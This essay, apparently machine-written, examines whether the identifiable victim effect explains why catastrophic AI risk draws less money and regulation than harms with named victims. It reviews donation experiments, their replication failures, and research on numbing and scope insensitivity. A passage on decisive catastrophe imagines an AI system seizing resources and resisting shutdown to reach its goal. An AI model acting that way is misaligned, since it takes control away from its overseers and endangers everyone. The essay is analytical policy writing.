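# Identifiable victims and catastrophic AI risk: how societies divide money and regulation between them

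## Identified victims, statistical lives and catastrophic AI risk

The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to help a particular person known to be in danger more than people in equal need whose identities nobody knows in advance. Scholars have discussed it mostly in relation to charity and health care, but it is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because AI can harm both kinds of victim. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group acting for families, announced three lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and blamed the company's negligence for the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight complaints from state attorneys general in the same week.

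By comparison, a hypothetical 1% chance that everyone alive dies amounts to more than 80 million expected deaths (the world's population of a little over 8 billion multiplied by the probability). The teenager's family can go to court and to the newspapers, but nobody can do so for the 80 million because nobody knows who they would be.

### Schelling's distinction

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished an individual life from a statistical life in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with his illustration. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needed thousands of dollars for an operation that would keep her alive until Christmas, Schelling expected the post office to be "swamped with nickels and dimes" for her. If people instead heard that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would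 get worse and preventable deaths would rise slightly, he expected hardly anyone to weep or write a cheque.

A case like the girl's occurred in 1987, when eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well. Americans sent her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein say that similar resources spent on preventive care would have saved hundreds of children, though they do not show the calculation.

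Schelling was looking for a way to decide what public safety is worth, not criticizing the donors. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) points out that his first paragraph limits the subject to "a statistical death". *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life* (Banzhaf, 2014) describes this as a switch from valuing lives to valuing risks. Schelling hoped the switch would avoid the moral problem of pricing a life, but in Banzhaf's judgment it made the problem worse. Economists still use the measure that came out of the essay, the value of a statistical life, which is the total a population would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death.

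### What "diffuse" can mean

The girl and the hospital patients differ in much more than whether a donor knows who they are. Her death is near and almost certain, and a gift could prevent it, while the patients' deaths are scattered across a state, hard to notice, and preventable through a tax. Jenni and Loewenstein complained that scholars had treated identified and statistical victims as a simple dichotomy, when several differences usually occur together and any one of them might explain why people respond differently. "Diffuse" is a natural word for the danger from advanced AI, but it is similarly imprecise because it can refer to at least six features of a risk.

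Whether victims can be identified depends partly on timing. In *The normative significance of identifiability*, Żuradzki (2018) distinguishes people whom a decision-maker can identify beforehand from those who become identifiable only afterwards, such as a worker who dies on a building site. In other cases, a particular person would have died, but nobody can find out who. After a mass vaccination, there may be no fact about who would have died without it, and Żuradzki reserves the word "statistical" for such cases. Most writers use it more loosely, for anyone whose identity nobody knows in advance. On either usage, a successful prevention programme leaves no identifiable survivors for journalists to interview.

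Concentration, the share of an at-risk group expected to die, is a separate factor. Twenty-five expected deaths among 100 people give each person a 25% chance of dying, while the same number among 50,000 gives each a 0.05% chance. In both cases, nobody needs to know beforehand who will die. Jenni and Loewenstein treat an identified victim as the extreme case, a group in which everyone will die, and in their experiments they found concentration to be the most important cause of the effect.

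The size of the group at risk often depends on how someone describes it. The 120 people killed in an air crash can be counted as 120 of the millions who flew that year or as all 120 on board. Until a test shows who is susceptible, a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population gives each person the same 10% risk as a disease that kills a tenth of people at random. Hammitt and Treich therefore treat statistical and identified lives as the ends of a continuum, and place each case according to how much is known about who bears the risk. Human extinction is hard to place because the risk is dispersed when judged by each person's chance beforehand, but as concentrated as possible when judged by the share of the group that would die if it happened.

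Harm to people who can't yet be identified is often delayed, but anonymity and delay are different. A builder who breathes in asbestos this year can be identified now, and may fall ill decades later. Nobody yet knows who will die on the roads tomorrow.

Another factor is probability, both of harm if nobody acts and of help working. Identified victims usually face near-certain death, and Jenni and Loewenstein note that people tend to give certain losses extra weight. For example, most would rather run an even chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for sure. Yet they also mention an effort to separate conjoined twins that went ahead even though the chance of surviving the operation was below 1%.

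A 1% chance of death for everyone alive can also mean two different things. If each person ran the risk independently, as with many illnesses, close to 80 million people would almost certainly die. If the risk came from a single event, there would be a 99% chance that nobody died of it and a 1% chance that everybody did. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases. Extinction through AI follows the single-event pattern, so at these odds an agency that spent money on preventing it would very probably have no visible results, whether or not the money was well spent.

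The number of victims also does not determine whether they are identified or statistical. In an example that Hammitt and Treich discuss, the philosopher John Broome imagined a construction project that will kill one worker, who is a statistical victim because nobody knows which worker it will be. The 33 miners trapped underground in Chile in 2010 were identified victims.

The last feature is whether anything similar has happened before. Insurers can use past crashes to price car insurance, but Kasirzadeh (2024) observes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the data behind numerical estimates of unprecedented risks can be scarce or unreliable. Grey and Segerie (2025) add in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no chance of recovery. Societies that usually improve their safety rules after accidents would have to improve the rules for such a disaster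 before it happened.

The teenager's case and the 1% risk differ in nearly all of these features. If people respond differently to the two, the reason may be the lack of named victims, the low probability or the lack of precedent. Only studies that vary one feature at a time can separate these explanations.

### Three groups of AI harm

Kasirzadeh describes a mainstream habit of separating AI's existential risks, which could end or permanently cripple civilisation, from "social" or "ethical" ones such as bias and loss of privacy. This division does not match Schelling's between statistical and identified lives, because only some of the harms AI is already doing have identified victims.

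Deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or videos of real people, usually have an identifiable victim, as do deaths that families blame on chatbots. The parallel with Schelling's girl is imperfect, because donors could still save her but nobody can save a teenager who has died. A law passed in that teenager's memory protects other, unidentified teenagers, so in AI policy an identified victim may be the reason statistical victims get help.

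Biased scoring is also a present harm, but its victims are much harder to identify. Suppose a company's software rejects 12% of qualified women and 10% of equally qualified men, and 50,000 qualified women apply. It rejects 6,000 of them, 5,000 of whom would have been rejected even at the men's rate. An auditor can establish that bias deprived about 1,000 women of a chance at a job. Most of the rejected women will never suspect bias, and none can show that she was one of the 1,000. Going by these figures alone, the odds are five to one that she was not.

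The remaining group is catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of control on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Grey and Segerie use narrower terms, calling a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if it doesn't allow recovery.

| | Chatbot death or deepfake | Biased scoring or hiring | AI catastrophe |
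|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone name the victims? | Yes, once the harm has happened | Rarely, even afterwards | Not in advance |
| Concentration | One person bears most of the harm | Thin, across everyone scored | Small chance for each person; a large share of humanity suffers if it happens |
| Delay | None | None | Disputed |
| Probability | Already happening | Already happening, though proof takes statistics | Disputed |
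| Number affected | Usually one per case | Often thousands | Up to everyone alive |
| Precedent | Yes | Yes | None |

Some evidence suggests that the first two columns draw different responses. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorted 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI failures, by who suffered. The categories included users, well-known people, job applicants and others who became subject to an AI system by doing something else, and members of the public who could not opt out. A known culprit seems to matter less than one might expect. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, appeared to provoke the greatest demand for a response and for legislation. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system brought little or no formal response.

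This is weak evidence about victims, though. Richards and colleagues warn of heavy sampling bias, and a database built from news stories probably misses many harms in which reporters had nobody to interview. Harms can also move between the groups. When a reporter finds one wrongly rejected applicant and tells her story, the applicant becomes an identified victim, but the number of people harmed stays the same.

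In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field of AI safety should include both social and catastrophic harms, and should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. They would distrust any sorting that sets the two kinds of harm against each other. Sorting by the visibility of victims is compatible with their view and arguably supports it, because it puts biased hiring and human extinction in the same group. In both cases, campaigners can't bring a victim to a hearing before the harm occurs.

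### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

How closely an AI catastrophe is connected to present harm depends partly on how it would happen. In the conventional picture, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, a highly capable AI system causes one abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. For example, a system pursuing a harmless-looking goal might seize resources and resist being switched off because both would help it reach that goal.

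Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact. Each leaves economies and political institutions less able to absorb the next, until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, deepfakes and tailored propaganda have made public argument nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. She compares the mechanism to an electrical grid failure, where one station's breakdown overloads its neighbours, and to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

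If she is right, some of the money spent on present harms also protects against catastrophe, and the two causes compete less than they appear to. But she argues from a thought experiment, gives no probability for the collapse, and grants that not every social harm has existential implications. A named deepfake victim could be an early victim of the process she describes or the victim of an isolated act of cruelty, and nobody could tell which from the single case. The overlap is even smaller for a sudden catastrophe, because rules against fake pornography do little to keep a highly capable system under human control.

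### What would count as overspending

Whether a society spends too much on identified victims depends on what else the money could have done. Suppose a rescue and a screening scheme cost $10 million each. The rescue will save one known person, while the screening will save ten people whom nobody will ever be able to identify. The rescue therefore costs $10 million per life saved and the screening $1 million. If a government can afford only one and chooses the rescue, the opportunity cost is the ten lives the screening would have saved.

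It is easy to overlook a policy's part in a death. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2005) said that when John dies of cancer, people say that cancer killed him, not the policy decision to stop paying for screening. Health planners have argued over whether to put prevention or treatment first. Żuradzki recounts a dispute about AIDS budgets in Africa, in which some authors held that prevention would save more people than treating the sick and that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". Their opponents replied that the sick still had a claim to priority.

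Lives saved per dollar therefore measures how strong the preference for identified victims is, but not whether it is wrong. Anyone who defends the $10 million rescue because its beneficiary is identified must believe that one identified life outweighs ten statistical ones. Someone who valued one identified life as much as three statistical ones would still choose the screening.

For catastrophes, the yardstick's "ten lives" may mean ten expected lives. One programme might lower a one-off risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million people. Another might lower the chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people by 1 in a million. Both save ten lives in expectation, but the second will almost certainly save no one.

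The calculations are even harder for AI. Experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe and how much any given grant would reduce it, and harms such as a lost job or a humiliating deepfake can't be counted as deaths. The causes also don't always compete for the same money. A prosecutor's budget for deepfake cases, for example, would probably not have gone to research on controlling advanced AI. If so, spending it on those cases did not reduce funding for the research.

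Someone who says that catastrophic AI risk gets less money and regulation because its victims have no names is making two claims. One is psychological, that people favour identified victims when the other features of the risk are equal. The other is causal, that this preference, rather than something else, explains how governments and donors treat AI. Calling the result a mistake adds an ethical claim, that the preference is unjustified. One of these claims can be false even if the other two are true. For example, people might favour named victims in every experiment, and be wrong to, while legislators neglected AI catastrophe only because they thought it improbable.

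## Whether people give more to a named victim

To test whether people favour identified victims, experimenters describe the same need to two groups, identify the victim to only one, and compare what each group gives. The best-known early experiments found large differences. Several much larger studies have since found none, and the average effect on donors now looks close to zero.

### Four candidate causes

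Schelling had offered an intuition without data. Jenni and Loewenstein, who believed their 1997 study was the first systematic one, tested four possible reasons why people give more to an identified victim. The first three were that her death is certain, that the risk is concentrated on her, and that news coverage makes her vivid. The fourth was timing, since people usually decide about her after the accident, when it is natural to ask who is responsible.

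They wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in one of these respects and asked 127 people, mostly students, how important it was to act. To test vividness, they described a crash victim on a remote road as either "a person" or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Of the 85 people who rated both versions, 64 scored them equally, and the rest leaned slightly towards the anonymous victim. Timing didn't have the predicted effect either, since more people favoured preventing a pesticide exposure than treating one. People rated deaths that were certain as more important than deaths that were only probable when they saw the scenarios separately, but not when they compared them side by side.

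The share of the group that could be saved mattered more. Of 86 people, 44 thought it more important to save all 25 people who die each year at one road interchange than to save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads, and 13 thought the opposite. The preference was just as common among people who compared the two programmes directly, which suggests that they would defend it on reflection. A second study, of 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, found the same pattern, but weaker. Jenni and Loewenstein wondered whether the identifiable victim effect was really a "percentage of reference group saved effect".

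Participants in these studies didn't give any money, though. They only rated importance, which cost them nothing. Jenni and Loewenstein also acknowledged that a programme that saves 25 out of 25 may simply sound more effective or believable than one that saves 25 out of 50,000.

### A recipient already chosen

Deborah Small and George Loewenstein doubted that group size fully explained why people give more to a named victim. Testing this was difficult because even a first name tells donors something about a victim, such as her sex, and they may be responding to that information instead of to the fact that she is a particular person. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem by telling donors nothing about the recipient and varying only the timing of the random draw that picked the recipient.

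In one laboratory experiment, 76 students each started with $10, and half then lost it all by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. The giver drew the recipient's number from a bag either just before or just after deciding how much to give, and never learned whose number it was. Students who drew the number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterward gave $2.12. About the same proportion of students gave something in both groups.

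In a field experiment, the researchers paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four families. Some people read that the charity had already chosen one of the families for its next house, and the rest read that it would choose one later. Donations averaged $2.93 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not, although no donor knew which family would benefit.

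This is about as clean a test of identification as any yet devised, but the statistical support was modest. If the timing made no difference, chance would still produce a difference as large as the gap in the laboratory about one time in fifty, and one as large as the gap in the field about one time in twenty.

### One child, eight children, millions

Real appeals give much more information about victims than the fact that somebody has chosen them. In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked 247 students in Jerusalem how much they would give towards a life-saving drug that cost 1.5 million shekels, then about $300,000. Some students read about one sick child and others about eight, but the total cost was the same. The amount of detail also varied, from none to an age, a name and a photograph.

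A single child with all three details attracted average pledges of 84 shekels, compared with 47 for a single child with none. The details made no difference for the group of eight, which attracted average pledges of 43 shekels with them and 44 without. Kogut and Ritov concluded that identifying details increase giving mainly for individuals. They suggested that people form a coherent picture of one person more readily than of a group, and so feel more distress for that person. In their second study, of 112 students, distress was highest for the single pictured child, and students who reported more distress pledged more.

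Average pledges could vary widely for no obvious reason, though. Students who learned only that the single child was two years old pledged 26 shekels on average, while those who knew nothing about the child pledged 47. That difference was not statistically significant.

A third study used real money. Students who had earned ten shekels for taking part gave an average of 6.37 shekels to a single child and 3.22 to a group of eight children. But every child had a name and a photograph, so the result shows a preference for one victim over several, not for identified victims over unidentified ones.

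The most famous experiment on this question concerns Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to complete a survey, then gave them a letter from Save the Children. One version had a picture of Rokia and described her poverty and hunger. The other gave statistics, for example that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. The letter about Rokia raised an average of $2.83 per person, and the letter with statistics raised $1.17.

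Small and colleagues tested whether thinking harder would make people more consistent. Before some participants read their letter, the researchers told them that people usually react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Donations to Rokia fell to $1.36, while those to the statistical victims barely changed, at $1.26. In another study, Rokia's story alone raised $2.38 and the statistics alone $1.14, but a letter with both raised only $1.43. People who had just done arithmetic problems also gave Rokia less than people who had just answered questions about their feelings, but the two groups didn't differ in how much they gave to statistical victims.

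Small and colleagues inferred that deliberate thought can suppress sympathy for an individual victim but does not create sympathy for statistical victims. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," they wrote. This result is discouraging for campaigners because it implies that telling donors about the bias would reduce total giving without helping statistical victims.

But the letters didn't differ only in whether the victim was identified. One described a single child, with a photograph, and promised that the money would go to her, while the other described millions of people in several countries. A donor might reasonably have thought that $3 would matter to Rokia but make little difference to 11 million people. Small and colleagues recognised this "drop in the bucket" explanation and used the arithmetic task partly to address it. Their evidence on sympathy was mixed. Readers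 of the two letters didn't differ significantly in how upset or touched they said they were, although feelings and donations were more closely correlated among those who had read about Rokia.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, link donors' feelings to how clearly they can picture a victim and how much good they think a gift would do. They argue that identification and the number of victims affect giving through different mechanisms. If so, experiments that change both at once, like the one with Rokia, can't show which caused the difference in giving.

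### What a correlation of .05 means

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 comparisons from 13 articles. They found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The average effect is about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual donations vary around their average. In the first Rokia experiment the standard deviation was about $2, so an effect of that size would have been roughly 20 cents per person. Small and colleagues found a difference of $1.66 in that experiment, about eight times as much. If donations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen donor who saw the identified victim will give more than a randomly chosen donor from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if identification has no effect.

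An extra 20 cents per letter could matter to a charity that sends out a million letters, but a researcher would struggle to detect it. An experiment needs nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a difference that small, and the founding donation experiments had between about 28 and 118. If the true effect is this small, a small experiment can reach statistical significance only by overestimating it. Journals that prefer significant results will then publish mostly overestimates, so the average of published studies will be too high.

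Lee and Feeley looked for this publication bias and found no serious sign of it. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed the same studies with methods that correct for the bias, and found moderate evidence of it. The corrected estimate was a correlation of .002, which in the Rokia experiment would mean a difference of less than one cent.

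They also calculated a Bayes factor of 14.93 against the effect. This means the results were about 15 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should end up about 94% confident that there is no effect. The exact figure depends on how large the analysts assumed the effect would be if it existed. But the raw studies support the same conclusion. The three largest all had results near zero, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of .004.

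### The replications

Maier and colleagues also ran their own version of the Rokia experiment and found no effect. According to the *Sympathy and callousness* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, and the upper end of the margin of error was 0.3%.

The Jerusalem experiment also failed to replicate. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,003 Americans online and excluded those who failed preset checks, leaving 1,835. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs, and said how much of a hypothetical $5 they would donate. Neither identification nor the number of children made a detectable difference to donations, distress or sympathy.

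Majumder and colleagues also added versions that stated the children's nationality. Participants offered less to children with Russian names and nationality than to American children or children they knew nothing about. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, twice the average effect in the 2016 meta-analysis. Identifying a victim can therefore reduce help if donors learn that the victim is an outsider.

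In *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the earlier result that both replications had set out to repeat. They asked whether people help an identified child because they care about the child or because they would feel guilty if they refused. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data, so that a null result had as good a chance of publication as a positive one.

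The 3,671 participants chose, with real money, between taking 60 pence and leaving a child in poverty 10 pence, or taking 50 pence and giving the child 50. In one version they knew both payments, and in the other they knew only their own but could click a button to see the child's for free. Someone who cares about the child should click, while someone who gives mainly to avoid guilt may prefer not to know.

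Guilt, or at least the wish to avoid an uncomfortable choice, mattered a good deal. When participants had full information, more than 90% chose the generous option. When the child's payment was hidden, more than half never clicked to reveal it, and the share choosing the generous option fell to roughly 60%.

Identifying the child made no difference to generosity. With full information, 93% of participants were generous to a child the researchers had already selected and 92% to one they had yet to select. In a second experiment, 91% were generous when shown the child's name, age, nationality and photograph, and 93% when not shown these details. Because Vu and colleagues found no effect, they could not say whether identification works through concern or guilt.

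### What defenders can still say

Defenders of the effect can point to weaknesses in all of these tests. Vu and colleagues suspected a ceiling effect, since 92% of people were already generous to an anonymous child. Being generous also cost only 10 pence. The hidden version left plenty of room for an increase, but the named and photographed child still did no better, with 64% of people choosing generously compared with 66% for the unnamed child. This only partly answers the objection, because they had expected hiding the information to weaken any effect of identification.

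Majumder and colleagues had a similar problem. They capped donations at $5, and the average offer was already about $3, while the Jerusalem students could name any sum. They also recruited American online workers instead of Israeli students and showed them slightly distorted copies of the original photographs. Any of these differences could have hidden a real effect. Hypothetical money is a less likely explanation, because the original pledges were hypothetical too. Majumder and colleagues also point out that an effect limited to certain people or pictures would have fewer practical implications.

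Defenders of the effect can find more support in the meta-analysis. Its 41 comparisons included eight in which the identified victims were a group, where Kogut and Ritov would not have predicted an effect. It also included the participants whom Small and colleagues had warned about the bias. Both choices lower the average. For single identified victims, Lee and Feeley found a correlation of .10, twice the overall figure. They also left out Small and Loewenstein's two experiments from 2003 because they did not consider the recipients real victims, so the pooled result provides little evidence about the effect of choosing a recipient in advance. The registered report did test for that effect and found none.

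Lee and Feeley examined 15 features of the studies, and only the number of identified victims made a clearly significant difference. The average correlation was .13 in field studies, .08 where people gave real money, .08 where the victims were poor and .07 where there was a photograph, but these averages don't establish that any of those conditions strengthens the effect. The difference between studies with and without photographs, for example, could easily be due to chance. "Field study" is also a loose term. Small and colleagues used it for handing letters to people on a campus, which is quite different from a charity's ordinary fundraising.

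The second experiment in the registered report comes close to a direct test of this favourable combination. Over 1,700 participants took part, with real donations and a photograph of one child in poverty, and identifying the child did not increase donations. However, Vu and colleagues used a picture with a neutral expression, and they cite earlier work in which sad faces raised more. A small effect is therefore still possible for some appeals, but not the large and general one that the Rokia experiment seemed to show.

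The $700,000 donated to Jessica McClure shows that one named victim can attract an enormous response, but names could still make little difference on average. People remember her case because it was exceptional, and nobody has counted the identified children whose appeals raised almost nothing.

### From donors to public budgets

If naming a victim changes the average donation by a few cents at most, a preference for named victims, added up across voters or officials, probably does not explain why governments spend more on some dangers than on others. Anyone who explains the neglect of catastrophic AI risk this way would have to show that the preference is much stronger in politics than in charity.

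They would probably also need a stronger kind of preference than most of these experiments measured. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) distinguishes a weak form of preference, where the two projects are equally efficient, from a strong form, where they are not. Preferring an identified victim when the cost per life is the same doesn't reduce the number of lives saved. A government that chooses the $10 million rescue over the screening has the strong form, and a donor's extra 20 cents for Rokia is poor evidence of the strong form.

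Jenni and Loewenstein's finding about group size fits the explanation even less well. If people care most about saving a large share of those in danger, preventing human extinction should appeal to them, unless they think only of each person's small chance of dying. How people judge very large numbers and very small probabilities is a separate problem.

Still, none of the donation experiments here tested whether an identified victim affects which problems people hear about. Experimenters give every participant a letter, so the statistical victims get as much attention as the identified one. Newspapers, however, have to decide whether to run a story, and their reporters need somebody to interview. An identified victim could therefore have a large effect on public awareness of a problem, even if people would give equally to two problems once they had heard of both.

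Legislators also differ from donors in that they spend other people's money, often after months of lobbying, and may expect voters or journalists to blame them for a named person's death. These incentives could favour identified victims even if no legislator felt more sympathy for them. Researchers have started to look beyond charity, and *A Life, Not a Nameless Victim* (2026) examines whether photographs of murder victims taken while they were alive affect judgments of guilt. But a juror considers one case at a time, while a legislature has to divide a budget among many, so researchers would have to study laws and spending directly to learn how legislatures treat identified victims.

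## How people judge large numbers and unprecedented disasters

People could neglect a catastrophe even if they cared equally about named and unnamed victims. A billion deaths might trouble them only slightly more than a million, or they might underestimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Psychologists have found evidence of both tendencies, but several of the best-known experiments gave different results when other researchers repeated them.

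### Falling concern per victim

The 19th-century scientists Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner showed that the stronger a stimulus already is, the less people notice an addition to it. People easily notice the light from a second candle in a dark room, but hardly notice the light from a hundredth. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) looked for the same pattern in how people value lives, and called it psychophysical numbing.

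In one experiment, people judged the size of wars by their death tolls. Perceived size grew in proportion to the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. When the experimenters gave the same losses as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, meaning that perceived size grew almost in direct proportion to deaths.

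Suppose that concern about future deaths followed the 0.32 curve, and that people multiplied that concern by the probability of the deaths. A 1% chance that all 8 billion people die would then worry them about as much as the certain deaths of 4,500 people, even though the expected number of deaths is 80 million. This is only an illustration, since judging past wars is a different task from deciding how much to spend on a future risk.

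In experiments, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues kept the number of lives saved constant and varied the number at risk. They asked 162 students whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugee camps, where it would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.5 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.5 for camps of 250,000. They would have sent the plane to the smaller camps 93% of the time and to the larger ones 59% of the time.

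Another 165 students imagined running a foundation and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. Most required more lives saved when the disease was more common. Among those who did, the median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the students ranked three treatments side by side, more than 60% ordered them by the number of lives saved, even though the treatment that saved the most lives reduced deaths from its disease by only 7%.

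Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the 1997 studies with 4,799 British and American participants. They replicated the result of the plane experiment twice. In the other study, students had compared aid for one of the camps with a jobs or transport programme, and the researchers got the opposite of the original result three times. Participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 250,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 11,000. A larger problem can therefore make the same number of lives seem more or less worth saving, depending on how researchers ask.

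Comparing options seems to help large groups of victims outside the laboratory too. Meier's *Compassion for all* found that appeals on GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site where visitors see many appeals at once, raised more money when they seemed to be for more victims. Legislators also compare programmes when they write a budget, so they may be less prone to numbing than a donor who reads a single letter.

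### Suppressed emotion

Numbing means that each additional victim adds less concern. Some psychologists make the stronger claim that compassion collapses, meaning that people feel less for a group than for one person. *Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) proposes that people hold back their feelings for large groups because they expect those feelings to be overwhelming or expensive. If so, asking for money to prevent a catastrophe could reduce people's concern about it.

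Cameron and Payne showed 120 students pictures of either one child or eight children from Darfur, and told half of them that they would later have to say how much they would donate. Students who had heard nothing about donations felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those expecting the question felt slightly less compassion for eight. Cameron and Payne described this as a collapse of compassion, but the difference was well within the range of chance. In a second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt. Seeing more children made students less upset only if they scored well on a questionnaire about controlling emotions.

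In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022) repeated the first experiment with 1,177 Americans. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the instructions mentioned donating.

The instructions may not have worked as intended. A third of the people who had read that they would report a donation said they hadn't expected the question, while more than half of the others said they had. Hagman and colleagues therefore regrouped participants by what they said they had expected, but still found no collapse in compassion. Paul Slovic, one of the team, had worked on the refugee-camp studies and favours a rival theory, that emotions simply respond weakly to large numbers. Greater compassion for eight children doesn't fit that theory well either, though eight is not a large number.

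### Insensitivity to scope

Economists encountered a similar problem when they tried to price environmental damage. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, what Exxon owed depended partly on how much Americans valued wildlife that most of them would never see. In research that Exxon funded, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) used one way of measuring such values. They asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

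Critics of such surveys, including the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, argued that answers like these can't be prices. A person who says "$80" may be expressing a general wish to help birds, or buying the satisfaction of having done something good. Defenders replied that the bird survey was a poor test because it had also told people that the birds made up "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, which all sound small. They pointed to other surveys in which people offered more for larger benefits. In its 1993 report, a US government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow accepted that careful surveys could be a starting point for assessing damages, but wanted evidence that the answers varied with the scale of the damage.

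The dispute matters for extinction because people whose answers barely change with the number of deaths may place little value on additional lives, or may only be unable to turn their values into numbers. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. To help participants with the numbers, they first asked half of them the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million.

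Considering the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but the two groups gave almost the same answers when they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education. In another experiment, a short course in multiplying probabilities by harms changed neither the threshold nor the priorities. Difficulty with large numbers therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason people put other issues first. Coleman and colleagues suggest that some people may think present suffering is more urgent, or doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk.

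### Disasters nobody remembers

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In a 1973 experiment, they read out lists naming 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Afterward, 80 of the 99 listeners wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

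Availability is usually a reasonable guide, because common events are easier to remember, but nobody can remember an event that has never happened. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener made this part of his 2016 argument about the "tragedy of the uncommons", the neglect of rare and extreme risks. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) summarise his argument that people concentrate on risks with memorable historical examples and so neglect new kinds of risk and major catastrophes.

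Even so, most people give extinction more than a tiny probability, which suggests they don't dismiss it altogether. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The median estimate in a separate survey of 80 experts was 6%. The public's figures may not mean much, since someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write "5%" because it is a small round number. Films about killer robots can also give people vivid examples of disasters that have never happened.

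Availability may have more influence on whether people think about a risk unprompted. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite widely publicised expert warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as newspapers covered suicides that families blamed on chatbots. The donation experiments couldn't have detected such an effect, but the rise in searches doesn't show whether people were responding to the victims, the lawsuits or the novelty of the story.

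### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

Even someone who takes the risk seriously may see extinction as only slightly worse than other disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction would rule out all future generations, but he expected most people to disagree.

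Derek Parfit argued that the difference between near-extinction and extinction is greater than the difference between peace and near-extinction. Schubert and colleagues tested whether people agree by asking them to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Among British participants who read the unaltered version and ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% agreed with Parfit. Other participants read altered versions, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment in the United States.

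| What participants read | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% |
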